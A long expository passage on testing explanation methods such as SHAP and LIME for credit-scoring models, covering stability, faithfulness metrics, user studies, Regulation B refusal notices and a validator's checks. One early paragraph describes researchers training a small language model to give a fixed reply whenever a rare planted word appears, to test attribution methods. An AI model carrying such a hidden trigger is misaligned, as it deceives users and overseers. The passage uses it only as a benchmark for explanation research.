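Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not hold for real ones. In their own comparison, Integrated Gradients and LIME had similar errors on the hand-built network with cancelling features (0.175 and 0.179), but on networks trained to do the same task, the errors were 0.060 for Integrated Gradients and 0.253 for LIME. The hand-built network would therefore have given a lender little help in choosing between the two methods. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the conflict over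 many neurons, so fewer slopes vanish. The trained networks are more realistic, but they fit the task imperfectly, so some of the measured error may again come from the answer key rather than the explanation methods.

The gap can be even wider for language models. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small model to give a fixed reply whenever a rare word appeared in the prompt, then measured how much of the credit each explanation method gave to that word. The method of removing one token at a time scored a perfect 1.000 on one version but only 0.078 on the other. The version with the perfect score had received much heavier training on the planted word and was less like a normal model. Its accuracy on school maths problems was 8.0%, compared with 50.8% for the other.

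A lender can narrow the gap by testing a method on its own records. It could fit a short formula or a small tree to them, run the explanation software with the settings and background data it uses for the real model, and compare the output with the formula or tree. This preserves the real correlations between features, their missing values and their odd distributions. It would also show whether the software splits credit between the missed payment and the late fee when the formula uses only one of them. The simple model would not reproduce the complex interactions that made the lender want a post hoc explanation, so the lender would still need to check the real model directly.

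## Measuring stability and usefulness to the reader

An explanation method can recover a short formula correctly and still give the refused applicant one main reason on Monday and another on Tuesday. To find out why, an analyst has to change one thing at a time:

| What changes | What stays the same | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Model, case, background data | Spread of each attribution, how often the main reason changes |
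| Background data | Model, case | Overlap of the top features |
| The case, slightly | Model, settings | Local Lipschitz estimate, maximum sensitivity |
| The model, after retraining | Cases, settings | Rank correlation, overlap of the top features |

A good result in one row is weak evidence of good results in the others. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also includes sensitivity to the method's own settings, such as LIME's kernel width.

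### New seeds and new background data

Like LIME's explanations, sampled SHAP values vary between seeds. Suppose the software estimates the refused applicant's values from 10 random arrival orders, with the all-zero reference. The true values are 35 for card use and 25 for the missed payment, but the missed payment ranks first in 17% of runs. The main reason therefore differs between two runs 28% of the time. With 100 orders, the wrong feature ranks first in fewer than one run in 2,000. This instability comes entirely from the calculation, and using more samples removes it. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate.

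Using more arrival orders doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of background data. If the lender draws 100 past applicants as the background and calculates everything else exactly, card use leads by 5 points on average, but the missed payment still overtakes it in about 6% of draws.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this on real data. They explained each case five times with KernelSHAP, using a new background of 100 rows each time, and compared every pair of results. One of their measures was

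top-k Jaccard distance = 1 − (features in both top-k lists) / (features in either list)

The measure is 0 when the lists contain the same features and 1 when they share none. For a neural network trained on a public dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. That dataset has ten features, so the software could run all 1,024 combinations of them, and nearly all of the variation therefore probably came from the background data. On two much smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs.

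The straight-line distance between the two lists of attributions suggested no problem, because it almost never exceeded the threshold that Hwang and colleagues had set with random attributions. Both measures can be right, since small changes can reorder features with nearly equal attributions. A lender that sends applicants a short list of reasons should care about the order, but an analyst who reads the numbers can see that the top features are almost tied.

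Summarising the background as a few cluster centres made the runs agree much better with each other, but on a different result from the one the full background gave. For a decision tree on the same data, the top three features differed from the full-background result by more than the threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples.

### A slightly different case

The usual measures of how an explanation φ responds to a small change in the case are

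local Lipschitz estimate = largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for x′ close to x

maximum sensitivity = largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ for x′ within a distance r of x

The double bars mean straight-line distance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the Lipschitz estimate, which measures a rate of change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed maximum sensitivity, which measures the amount of change.

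Neither measure has a value that is good for every method. If the features can take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient of the model 10 + 35A + 25B is the same everywhere, so its Lipschitz estimate is 0. The SHAP values with the all-zero reference are 35A and 25B, so their estimate is 35, although nothing is wrong with them. Variation between random seeds also inflates the estimate. If two runs on the same case typically differ by 2 points, comparing cases 0.01 apart gives a ratio of about 200 even when the small change has no effect. An analyst should therefore measure this variation first.

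An explanation can also change sharply because the model does. Take the capped score min(x₁ + x₂, 1) for two nearly identical applicants:

| Applicant | Score | Gradient | SHAP values, all-zero reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = x₂ = 0.49 | 0.98 | 1, 1 | 0.49, 0.49 |
| x₁ = x₂ = 0.51 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The gradient has a Lipschitz ratio of 50 here, and the ratio grows without limit as the two applicants move closer to the cap. But the gradient is correct for both applicants, since a small increase in either warning sign raises the first applicant's score and doesn't change the second's. The SHAP values barely move because they don't measure the effect of a small increase.

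Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour changes. They divide the relative change in the explanation by the change in the inputs, the network's internal values or its output. This is an improvement in principle, but the version that uses the output would still penalise the gradient above, because the two scores are almost equal but the slopes are not. Relative change is also undefined for any feature with an attribution of 0, such as the late fee.

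A more direct check is to alter both cases in the same way and run the model. If the model responds differently, the change in the explanation reflects the model's behavior. If it responds in the same way but the explanations imply otherwise, at least one of them is wrong.

A truthful but unstable explanation can be useful to some readers and not to others. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the network's probability for the breed moved from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient map looked completely different. A gradient involves no sampling, so each map correctly described the network's slopes at its own picture. The maps may help an engineer debug the network, but neither is a good account of how it recognises dogs.

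### Perfectly stable and worthless

A program that always attributes the output to the late fee alone, with attributions of 0, 0 and 60, gets a perfect result in every row of the first table. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation like this always gets the best possible score for maximum sensitivity. Its infidelity, with one feature set to 0 at a time, is (50² + 40² + 60²)/3 ≈ 2,567, compared with 150 for the SHAP values. A stability score is therefore of little use without a faithfulness score.

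Stability and faithfulness can conflict, as the proof about rankings of correlated features showed, but improving one doesn't always harm the other. For gradients on handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's averaging cut maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The capped score illustrates a likely reason. At 0.51, the exact gradient predicts that removing a warning sign will change nothing, but the score falls by 0.49. An average over nearby points includes some slopes of 1, so it predicts this large change better, although it is now wrong about very small ones. Sarpong and Commey describe the real tension as between fidelity at a point and fidelity across its neighbourhood.

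### Retrained models

In *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron, 2021), staff at the European Central Bank warned that routine retraining can change the explanation for an unchanged case, and asked that both engineers and business experts be able to detect this. The new explanation may accurately reflect a change in the model, as it would if retraining replaced the credit model with its twin.

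Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six types of model 20 times each to predict whether medical shipments travel by air, and ranked the 47 features by average absolute SHAP value. They compared the rankings from every pair of training runs:

| Model | Rank correlation, all features | Jaccard similarity, top five |
|---|---|---|
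| Random forest | 0.76–0.79 | 0.76 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.76–0.79 | 0.80 |

Logistic regression had the highest rank correlation, at 0.917, but the tree models had the most stable top fives. Many of the 47 features hardly matter, and in the tree models their order was mostly noise, which lowered the correlation. Between different types of model, rank correlations were high, from 0.83 to 0.98, because the models agreed on which features were unimportant, but the top fives had an average similarity of only 0.44, or roughly three features in common. A validator who cares about the main reasons should ask for the overlap of the top features.

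Each of the 20 runs also used a new split of the data, so the figures don't isolate the effect of retraining. In one of their experiments with 50 models, Caraker and colleagues found that 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order when the test data varied, compared with 23% when it stayed fixed.

### Metamorphic tests

Retrained models also make metamorphic testing possible. Software engineers use this method when nobody knows the correct output of a program. They check instead that several outputs are related as they should be. For example, a search engine should not find more results when a user adds a restriction.

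Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, applied this to explanations. They trained 85 models to predict Californian house values and another 85 to predict the quality of red wine, and kept those with an error within 15% of the best. That left 16 housing models and 27 wine models. They then shifted one feature at a time for 50 test cases and counted how often each of five relations failed:

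| Relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few pairs |
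| Features with almost no attribution have almost no effect on the prediction or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random attributions served as a control. They failed the fourth relation every time, and their rank correlation with the features' real effects was about 0. The correlations for SHAP and LIME were 0.63 and 0.71 on housing but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine. The explanations therefore contained information about the models, though not much for wine.

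The third relation has the worst result, a failure rate of 76%. That is no better than chance, since coin flips would satisfy both halves of the relation about a quarter of the time. Spieker and colleagues suggest that when SHAP gives two good models different top features, the difference often comes from SHAP and not from the models. But only about a tenth of the pairs had different top features under SHAP, and all the housing models used gradient boosting.

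A failed relation doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, as Spieker and colleagues acknowledge. The first relation tests the effects of changes, which SHAP doesn't measure. In the credit model, SHAP with the all-zero reference correctly gives card use a value of 0 for someone with a missed payment but low card use, although changing card use would move the score most. LIME's coefficients are closer to such effects, which may be why LIME did slightly better.

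LIME also gave all 27 wine models the same top feature in almost every case. That feature may dominate in the models, or LIME may be insensitive to differences between them, as a constant explanation would be. Spieker and colleagues don't determine which, but an analyst could settle it by shifting each feature separately and seeing which one changes each model's predictions most.

### Do good scores go together?

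Pereira and colleagues scored LIME, KernelSHAP and the removal of one feature at a time on five metrics. They don't report correlations between the metrics, but their averages show that a method can do well on one and badly on another. These are the results for accurate models (F1 scores of 90–95%), on cases that every model classified correctly:

| Metric | Better | LIME | KernelSHAP | One-feature removal |
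|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | Higher | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.824 |
| Selectivity (a deletion test) | Lower | 0.538 | 0.571 | 0.530 |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 0.181 | 1.362 | 0.641 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Lower | 0.172 | 2.592 | 3.531 |
| Complexity | Lower | 3.572 | 3.815 | 2.066 |

LIME was by far the most stable method and the least faithful by the first metric. Its stability may be partly an artefact of combining a very narrow kernel with a ridge penalty, since coefficients close to zero have little room to vary. Much of one-feature removal's score of 0.824 comes from the test working in the same way as the method, as Pereira and colleagues note. The deletion test hardly separates the three methods, so even the two faithfulness metrics compare them very differently. Averaging the five scores would hide these details.

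### What brevity costs

The complexity score in the last row measures how widely an explanation spreads its credit:

complexity = −(sum over features of pᵢ × ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total absolute attribution

The entropy of the features' shares of the credit is 0 when one feature gets all of it, and at most the natural logarithm of the number of features. For the refused applicant, the SHAP values 35, 25 and 0 score 0.68, and the conditional values 22.5, 7.5 and 7.5 score 0.95. Giving all the credit to the late fee scores 0, the best possible score.

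Shortening a true explanation can make it misleading. If the lender cuts "high card use and a missed payment" to "high card use", a reader may expect it to refuse everyone with high card use, but it accepts half of them. A short explanation can leave out more when the model is larger. Suppose an applicant scores 60 points above the reference and 30 features contribute 2 points each. A notice with four reasons covers 8 of the 60 points, and because the features are tied, a new seed could replace all four. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola similarly attribute LIME's particular sensitivity to small changes to its short explanations of images. Grouping related features, such as everything about payment history, shortens the list without discarding their contributions.

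### Can the reader predict the model?

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes two common tests of whether an explanation helps people. In forward simulation, people see a case, usually with an explanation, and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they change a feature to obtain a different output. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures how much better people predict with the explanation than without it. Participants are told to predict the model's answer, not the correct one.

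The choice of test cases matters a great deal. Suppose a reader of the lender's notice assumes that the lender refuses everyone to whom the stated reasons apply:

| Stated reason | Correct for the four real kinds of applicant | Correct if the bank cancels the refused applicant's fee |
|---|---|---|
| High card use | 3 of 4 | Yes |
| Late fee | 3 of 4 | No |
| High card use and late fee | 4 of 4 | No |
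| High card use and missed payment | 4 of 4 | Yes |

With real applicants only, a false explanation gets full marks. The test has to include the altered cases that readers will ask about.

Another test is whether an explanation helps people catch the model's mistakes, and the early results were discouraging. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and a tool for additive models, and surveyed another 197. They tended to trust the tools too much, even though finding faults was part of their job. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) showed people models that predicted the prices of New York flats from two or eight features, with the formula either visible or hidden. People predicted the model's output best when they could see a two-feature formula, but seeing the formula made them worse at noticing when the model had badly mispriced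 an unusual flat. An explanation can help with prediction and hinder the detection of errors, so a lender needs to test both. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) sets out a suitable design, in which analysts review cases with and without explanations to show whether explanations raise confidence without improving decisions.

### How faithful is faithful enough?

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether more faithful explanations help people more. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether a short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Similar peaks and valleys occurred elsewhere by chance, so people needed a heat map to find the right stretch. Each person saw maps that overlapped with it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, they predicted the AI's answer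 for 20 new lines:

| Overlap | Average correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. At 70% overlap, most of the benefit was gone, and a further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference. The study could not establish whether the fall from 100% to 85% was real. Even with perfect maps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of their predictions right, and 11 of those 23 could not name the rule.

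A small experiment by Yeh and colleagues fits this pattern. Sixteen people used heat maps to judge whether a network was relying on a picture or its caption. Cutting the maps' infidelity from 0.55 to 0.35 raised accuracy only from 47% to 53%, but maps with an infidelity of 0 raised it to 88%. A modest gain on a faithfulness metric may not help readers. But the evidence comes from heat maps and artificial tasks, and a list of reasons for refusing credit may work differently because applicants already know what a missed payment is.

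Asking readers whether they understand an explanation is a poor substitute for testing them. In Baer and colleagues' study, 59% of the people with perfect maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 37% of the people whose maps had 55% overlap, even though their predictions were barely better than guessing. Self-ratings were related to performance only when the maps were fully correct, so a lender that asked applicants whether they understood a misleading notice would probably not discover that it was misleading.

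## How a validator checks an explanation

Readers often fail to notice that an explanation is misleading, so someone has to check it first. In a bank, this is the job of a validator, who reviews a model independently of the people who built it. Supervisors and consumer law specify only in general terms what the validator should look for.

### What supervisors ask

Banks in the euro area need permission from the European Central Bank (ECB) to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and EU law requires the models' estimates to be plausible and intuitive. In its guide to these models, the ECB (2026) expects a bank that uses machine learning to use explanation tools when the link between inputs and outputs is not obvious. The tools should provide global explanations, which show how much each risk driver contributes across all predictions and how the output changes with it,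 and local explanations, which show how much the key drivers contribute to each individual prediction.

The explanations should at least be "robust, accurate and actionable". An explanation is actionable if its recipient could act on it in their role, for instance by overriding the model's output. Suppose a credit officer sees the late fee among the reasons for the applicant's score of 70, learns that the bank has cancelled the fee, and overrides the refusal. The explanation was actionable, but the officer acted on a false reason, because the model would give a score of 70 even without the fee.

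The ECB also expects banks to document the weaknesses of their tools, especially tools that are themselves models, such as LIME's surrogates. Validators should review the tools at least once a year and use them to find where a model works badly and why its estimates differ from actual outcomes. The latest version of the guide, from June 2026, left these expectations unchanged from July 2025.

US supervisors ask for less. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, mentions interpretability measures and comparison with other models as practical ways to assess whether a model's design is sound. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a language model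 that writes reasons for refusals.

Supervisors know that the tools are imperfect. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limits:

- An explanation may not match what the model did.
- A small change in the input can produce a drastically different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- Nobody has a universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
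- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

They suggest that banks may need several methods for a complex model. They also note that existing guidelines require the most explanation for high-risk models, although a model may be rated high-risk partly because it is hard to explain.

### What a refusal notice has to get right

A validator cannot determine from this guidance whether a particular explanation is good enough, because that depends on how the explanation is used. One well-documented use is in the notices that US lenders send when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must either give the applicant the principal reasons for a refusal or tell them they have a right to ask for the reasons.

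According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the regulation, the reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason. It must give the actual reason even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as it might be for the age of the applicant's car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

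Under the accuracy rule, the lender may not name the late fee as a reason for refusing the applicant, because the credit model does not score the fee, even though it is correlated with default. Conditional SHAP values give the fee as many points as the missed payment, so they are unsuitable for choosing the reasons in a notice, even if they are useful for studying the data. The lender would have approved the loan if either card use or the missed payment had been different, so a notice that named only one of them would arguably break the rule against leaving out principal reasons.

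The accuracy rule is still in force despite recent changes. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew circulars stressing that the accuracy rule applies in full to complex algorithms. A 2026 rule then removed Regulation B's effects test, under which a practice could count as discrimination because of its results alone. Shanklin and colleagues note that neither change affected the notice requirements or their official interpretation.

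### How a lender can choose the reasons

The official interpretation allows various methods and describes two. In both, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One method uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Both suit a traditional scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor. They are harder to apply to the credit model because the extra 30 points come from card use and the missed payment together.

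Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a method that can handle such interactions. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. The lender picks a reference from the range of profiles it would accept, then divides the difference between the two scores with the single-reference SHAP rule. For a model with two features and an interaction, the first feature gets

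b₁ × (x₁ − r₁) + ½ × b₁₂ × (x₁ − r₁) × (x₂ + r₂)

Here x is the applicant, r is the reference, b₁ is the feature's own weight and b₁₂ is the weight of the combination. If the reference is an applicant with no problems, the result is again 35 for card use and 25 for the missed payment. The lender names the factors with the largest contributions and may treat several related features as one factor.

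Nair and colleagues prefer to divide the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment, because lenders typically fit their models on that scale. The choice hardly matters for this applicant, since card use gets 59% of the total on the log-odds scale and 58% on the original scale.

Shanklin and colleagues ask which of the method's choices can be justified by the purpose of a notice. They conclude that the reference should be close to the approval boundary, because a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, one of the two official methods uses applicants who barely passed, and applicants need to know where they fell short. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their own illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature.

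In the credit model, using a reference near the boundary can also leave a reason off the notice. The accepted applicants closest to the limit of 40 have high card use and no other problem, so a notice based on a comparison with them would name only the missed payment. A second comparison can use accepted applicants who have a missed payment and low card use. Averaging the two comparisons gives 25 to card use and 20 to the missed payment, so the notice names both.

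*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports a similar reversal in simulated credit records. The applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Delinquency was the leading reason when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. For the same applicant and model, revolving credit use became the leading reason when the comparison group was passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who were using 27% of their credit on average.

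The treatment of joint effects is less settled. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together raise the log-odds of default by 4 but have no effect separately. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the card use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the lender had recorded card use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

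Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would solve that problem, but in a model like the capped score, where improving either of two features alone changes nothing, it would leave both off the notice. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open. A lender can test pairs of changes as well as single ones. With 30 features and one alternative value for each, this takes 30 + 435 = 465 runs per applicant, which is practical for most credit models.

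### Nine steps for one notice

Suppose the lender's developers submit a notice for approval. It tells the refused applicant that the reasons were high card use, a recent missed payment and a recent late fee. The documentation states only that the software lists every feature with a positive SHAP value. The validator can check the notice in nine steps:

1. Write down what the explanation claims and how people will use it.
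2. Record the reference, the removal rule, the data and the random seeds.
3. Recompute the explanation independently.
4. Test the method on a model with a planted answer.
5. Change the inputs and compare the result with a random control.
6. Measure stability.
7. Examine subgroups and groups of correlated features.
8. Query the model directly.
9. Set limits on the explanation's use.

### The claim and the calculation

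A bare list of reasons is not a definite claim about the model, so the validator has to write one. Regulation B suggests claiming that the model uses every feature listed on the refusal notice, and that the notice omits no feature whose correction would have reversed the refusal. Because the applicant will use the notice to look for errors or improve a later application, the claim is about the model, and correlations in the lender's records are not evidence for it.

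Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for recording settings, which they say is not an agreed standard. Besides the settings in step 2, it covers the exact output that the method explains, how the analyst grouped the features, the results of checks and the known weaknesses. They fill it in for an illustrative credit model with 14 features, 1,000 reference cases and an infidelity of 0.012. The example shows that a completed form can still leave out important evidence. It gives no infidelity for random attributions, so a reader can't tell whether 0.012 is good, and it omits the stability measure that the checklist requires.

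When the validator asks for these details, the developers reply that they explained the predicted risk in percent, kept the three features separate, used all past applicants as the reference and applied the conditional removal rule. They calculated the values exactly, so there are no seeds to record. The conditional rule is the warning sign, because it can assign credit to features the model ignores.

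The validator then uses separately written code to recompute the values from the model and the records, and gets the same 22.5, 7.5 and 7.5 as the developers. A mismatch could have come from the developers using another version of the model or other background data, or from a bug in their software. The match shows only that they carried out their method correctly. With the marginal rule, the validator gets 21.25, 16.25 and 0, so the late fee is on the notice only because of the removal rule.

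For the planted test, the validator applies the developers' software to the formula 10 + 35A + 25B and the lender's records. The formula has no interaction and does not contain the late fee, so any credit for the fee is an error for the purpose of the notice. The software returns 17.5 for card use and 6.25 each for the missed payment and the fee. This failure on a simple formula is enough to rule out using the software to choose reasons in a more complicated model.

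### Input changes, stability and groups

The claim is about what would happen if the applicant's record were different, so the input-change test should set each problem to 0 instead of redrawing it from similar applicants. On this test, the submitted values have a faithfulness correlation of 0.655. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because randomly assigning the same three numbers to the three features does at least as well a third of the time.

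The marginal values have a correlation of 0.999, but with only three features, a correlation this high would occur by chance one time in six, so the random control is not convincing. The control is much more informative with 30 features, although the overall correlation could still be good when one of the reasons is false.

Some tests designed for credit validators would have favoured the wrong explanation. *Integrating traditional and non-traditional model risk frameworks in credit scoring* (du Toit, Schutte and Raubenheimer, 2024) proposes five tests of SHAP values and illustrates them with hypothetical data. One compares a feature's average SHAP value with the default rate in each range of the feature's values. Another checks whether features with large SHAP values also separate defaulters from other borrowers well. The other three cover stability over time, the share of applicants in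 each range and the features that contribute most.

If defaults match the model's scores, applicants with a late fee default 45% of the time and those without one 20%. The fee's conditional SHAP value follows the same pattern, averaging +6.25 for applicants with a late fee and −6.25 for those without one. Its marginal SHAP value is 0 for everyone. A validator who relied on the first test would therefore approve the conditional values and question the marginal ones. Because the test never involves running the model on a changed input, it can show whether the model's behaviour makes business sense but not whether an explanation describes that behaviour correctly.

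Stability matters less for this notice than it might for others. The calculation is exact, so new random seeds can't change the result. If the developers switched to marginal SHAP values with a small background sample, the order of the two real reasons could vary. But the notice doesn't need to rank its reasons, so the validator can ask the developers to leave out the order. Retraining is a bigger risk because if it replaced the model with its twin, the notice would have to name the late fee instead of the missed payment.

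Every applicant this lender refuses has the same three feature values, so there are no subgroups to compare. For a larger model, the validator should repeat the tests separately for groups such as men and women, applicants for different loan products, and people with short credit histories, since notices can be accurate on average but often wrong for one group.

A validator has to decide which correlated features to group. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, credit limit and utilisation as one block, because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit and changing only one of the three would create an impossible record. The missed payment and the late fee aren't linked by arithmetic in this way, and the lender knows which one its model uses, so the notice should name that one rather than "payment history".

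### Direct queries and access to the model

A validator can test each reason on the submitted notice with just three runs of the model. Removing the late fee leaves the score at 70, so the first part of the claim is false. The second part is true, because the notice includes both features that would have reversed the refusal if corrected.

These runs don't depend on the developers' software. A model's owner can make explanations misleading, so validators need direct access to the model itself.

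Getting access to a model is harder when a bank buys it from a vendor. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a UK survey in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Supervisors respond differently. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code and data, but still treats validation as important. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a vendor's model unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. The ECB expects contracts not to impede validation. A validator can run the queries above without the vendor's code, as long as they have permission to submit altered cases and see the scores. A bank can require that permission in the contract.

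### The verdict

The validator can now write a verdict that someone else could check:

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Decision | Reject the submitted notice. Approve a version that names high card use and the recent missed payment, without ranking them. |
| Reason | Removing the late fee leaves the score at 70. The developers' method also gives credit to the fee in a formula that does not contain it. |
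| Required change | Choose reasons by finding the smallest changes to an applicant's record that bring the score down to 40 or less. |
| Not established | Whether 30 is an accurate risk estimate for someone with high card use and a late fee but no missed payment. The records contain no such person. |
| Permitted use | Notices to applicants refused by this version of the model. |
| Prohibited uses | Claims about what causes default, and promises that a later application will succeed. |
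| Review | Repeat the tests after any retraining, after any change to the features or the limit of 40, and at least once a year. |

The fourth row concerns the model, not the notice. If the bank ever has to score such a person, it will rely on a number it has never been able to compare with outcomes.

### Thresholds without a standard

The late fee was an easy case because its effect was exactly zero. With a real model, the validator also has to decide how many wrong reasons, or how much variation, to tolerate. The ECB's guide gives no numerical limits for explanations. du Toit and colleagues know of no gold-standard metric that suits every type of model, and they expect the final tests to differ between uses and audiences. The validator therefore has to justify each threshold by what would happen to people if the explanation failed.

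The natural way to measure error in refusal notices is to count the people who receive a false reason. A lender that refuses 50,000 people a year and tolerates a 1% error rate would mislead 500 of them. Direct queries can show whether the rate is lower. If the true rate were 1%, a random sample of 300 notices would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A validator who checks 300 random notices and finds no false reasons can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The same confidence that it is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 notices without an error. Software can run the queries, so even the larger sample may be practical.

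To check stability, a validator can count how many applicants would get different reasons if the software ran again, because a rank correlation of 0.9 between repeated runs is hard to judge. For faithfulness metrics, the validator can require an explanation to score better than 99% of random rankings. The 99% threshold is a convention, like the 5% significance level in statistics, and passing it shows only that the explanation is better than chance.

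Thresholds should also differ between uses. A developer using SHAP to find faults can tolerate many false leads because each takes only a little time to investigate, but an applicant who gets a false reason may spend months fixing the wrong problem. The validator should write down the threshold before seeing the results, because it is easy to find a reason to accept a result such as 0.655 afterwards.

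### When to use a readable model instead

A lender could avoid much of this work by using a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Like Afroogh and colleagues, Rudin argued that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, and concluded that people should not have to rely on one for decisions that seriously affect them. Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, as credit records do. Many models usually predict about equally well on such data, so at least one is likely to be simple.

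A narrow statement about a complex model can be entirely true, so the argument about faithfulness is too strong. But a validator has to test such statements case by case, whereas with a readable formula they can see immediately that the late fee doesn't affect any decision.

The accuracy advantage of complex models depends on the data. In Selbæk and Hammer's 2026 comparison, complex models were on average only slightly more accurate than additive ones (0.917 against 0.900), but the gap for a particular lender could be larger or disappear. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the European Banking Authority, which says complex models may perform better, and Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, which say they don't always. Rudin's case is weaker for photographs, where a single pixel means little and neural networks have a much clearer advantage.

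Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry that banning hard-to-explain models would stop banks from managing risk better and serving customers well. They suggest allowing a model that falls somewhat short of the explanation standards if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank would then need safeguards such as frequent repeat tests, human oversight and automatic shutoffs for extreme situations. These safeguards could protect the bank from bad predictions, but they would not give refused applicants accurate reasons, which the lender owes them whichever model it uses.

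Readable models also have problems. A formula with 30 features and many interactions is too complex to follow in practice. In the experiment on New York flat prices, people who could see a model's formula were worse at noticing its serious mistakes than people who could not. A lender with a readable model still has to choose which reasons to list in a notice. Even if the model is purely additive, those reasons can change with the reference point used for comparison.

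Lenders can also restrict a complex model without making it fully readable. Nair and colleagues' case study uses a monotone neural network, in which the predicted risk can only move in one direction as a feature rises. If the network can never lower the predicted risk when card use rises, an applicant can at least be sure that reducing card use will not raise it.

For credit decisions based on a table of named features, lenders should have to justify using a complex model instead of a readable one. The ECB already expects banks to avoid unnecessary complexity and to weigh complexity against the gain in performance. To measure that gain, a lender can train the best readable model it can on the same records and count how many more defaults it would have to accept if it approved the same number of loans. If the difference is small, the readable model is the better choice. A readable model also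 lets the lender choose deliberately between models that perform almost equally well, for instance by using the missed payment instead of the late fee, rather than leaving that choice to chance during training.
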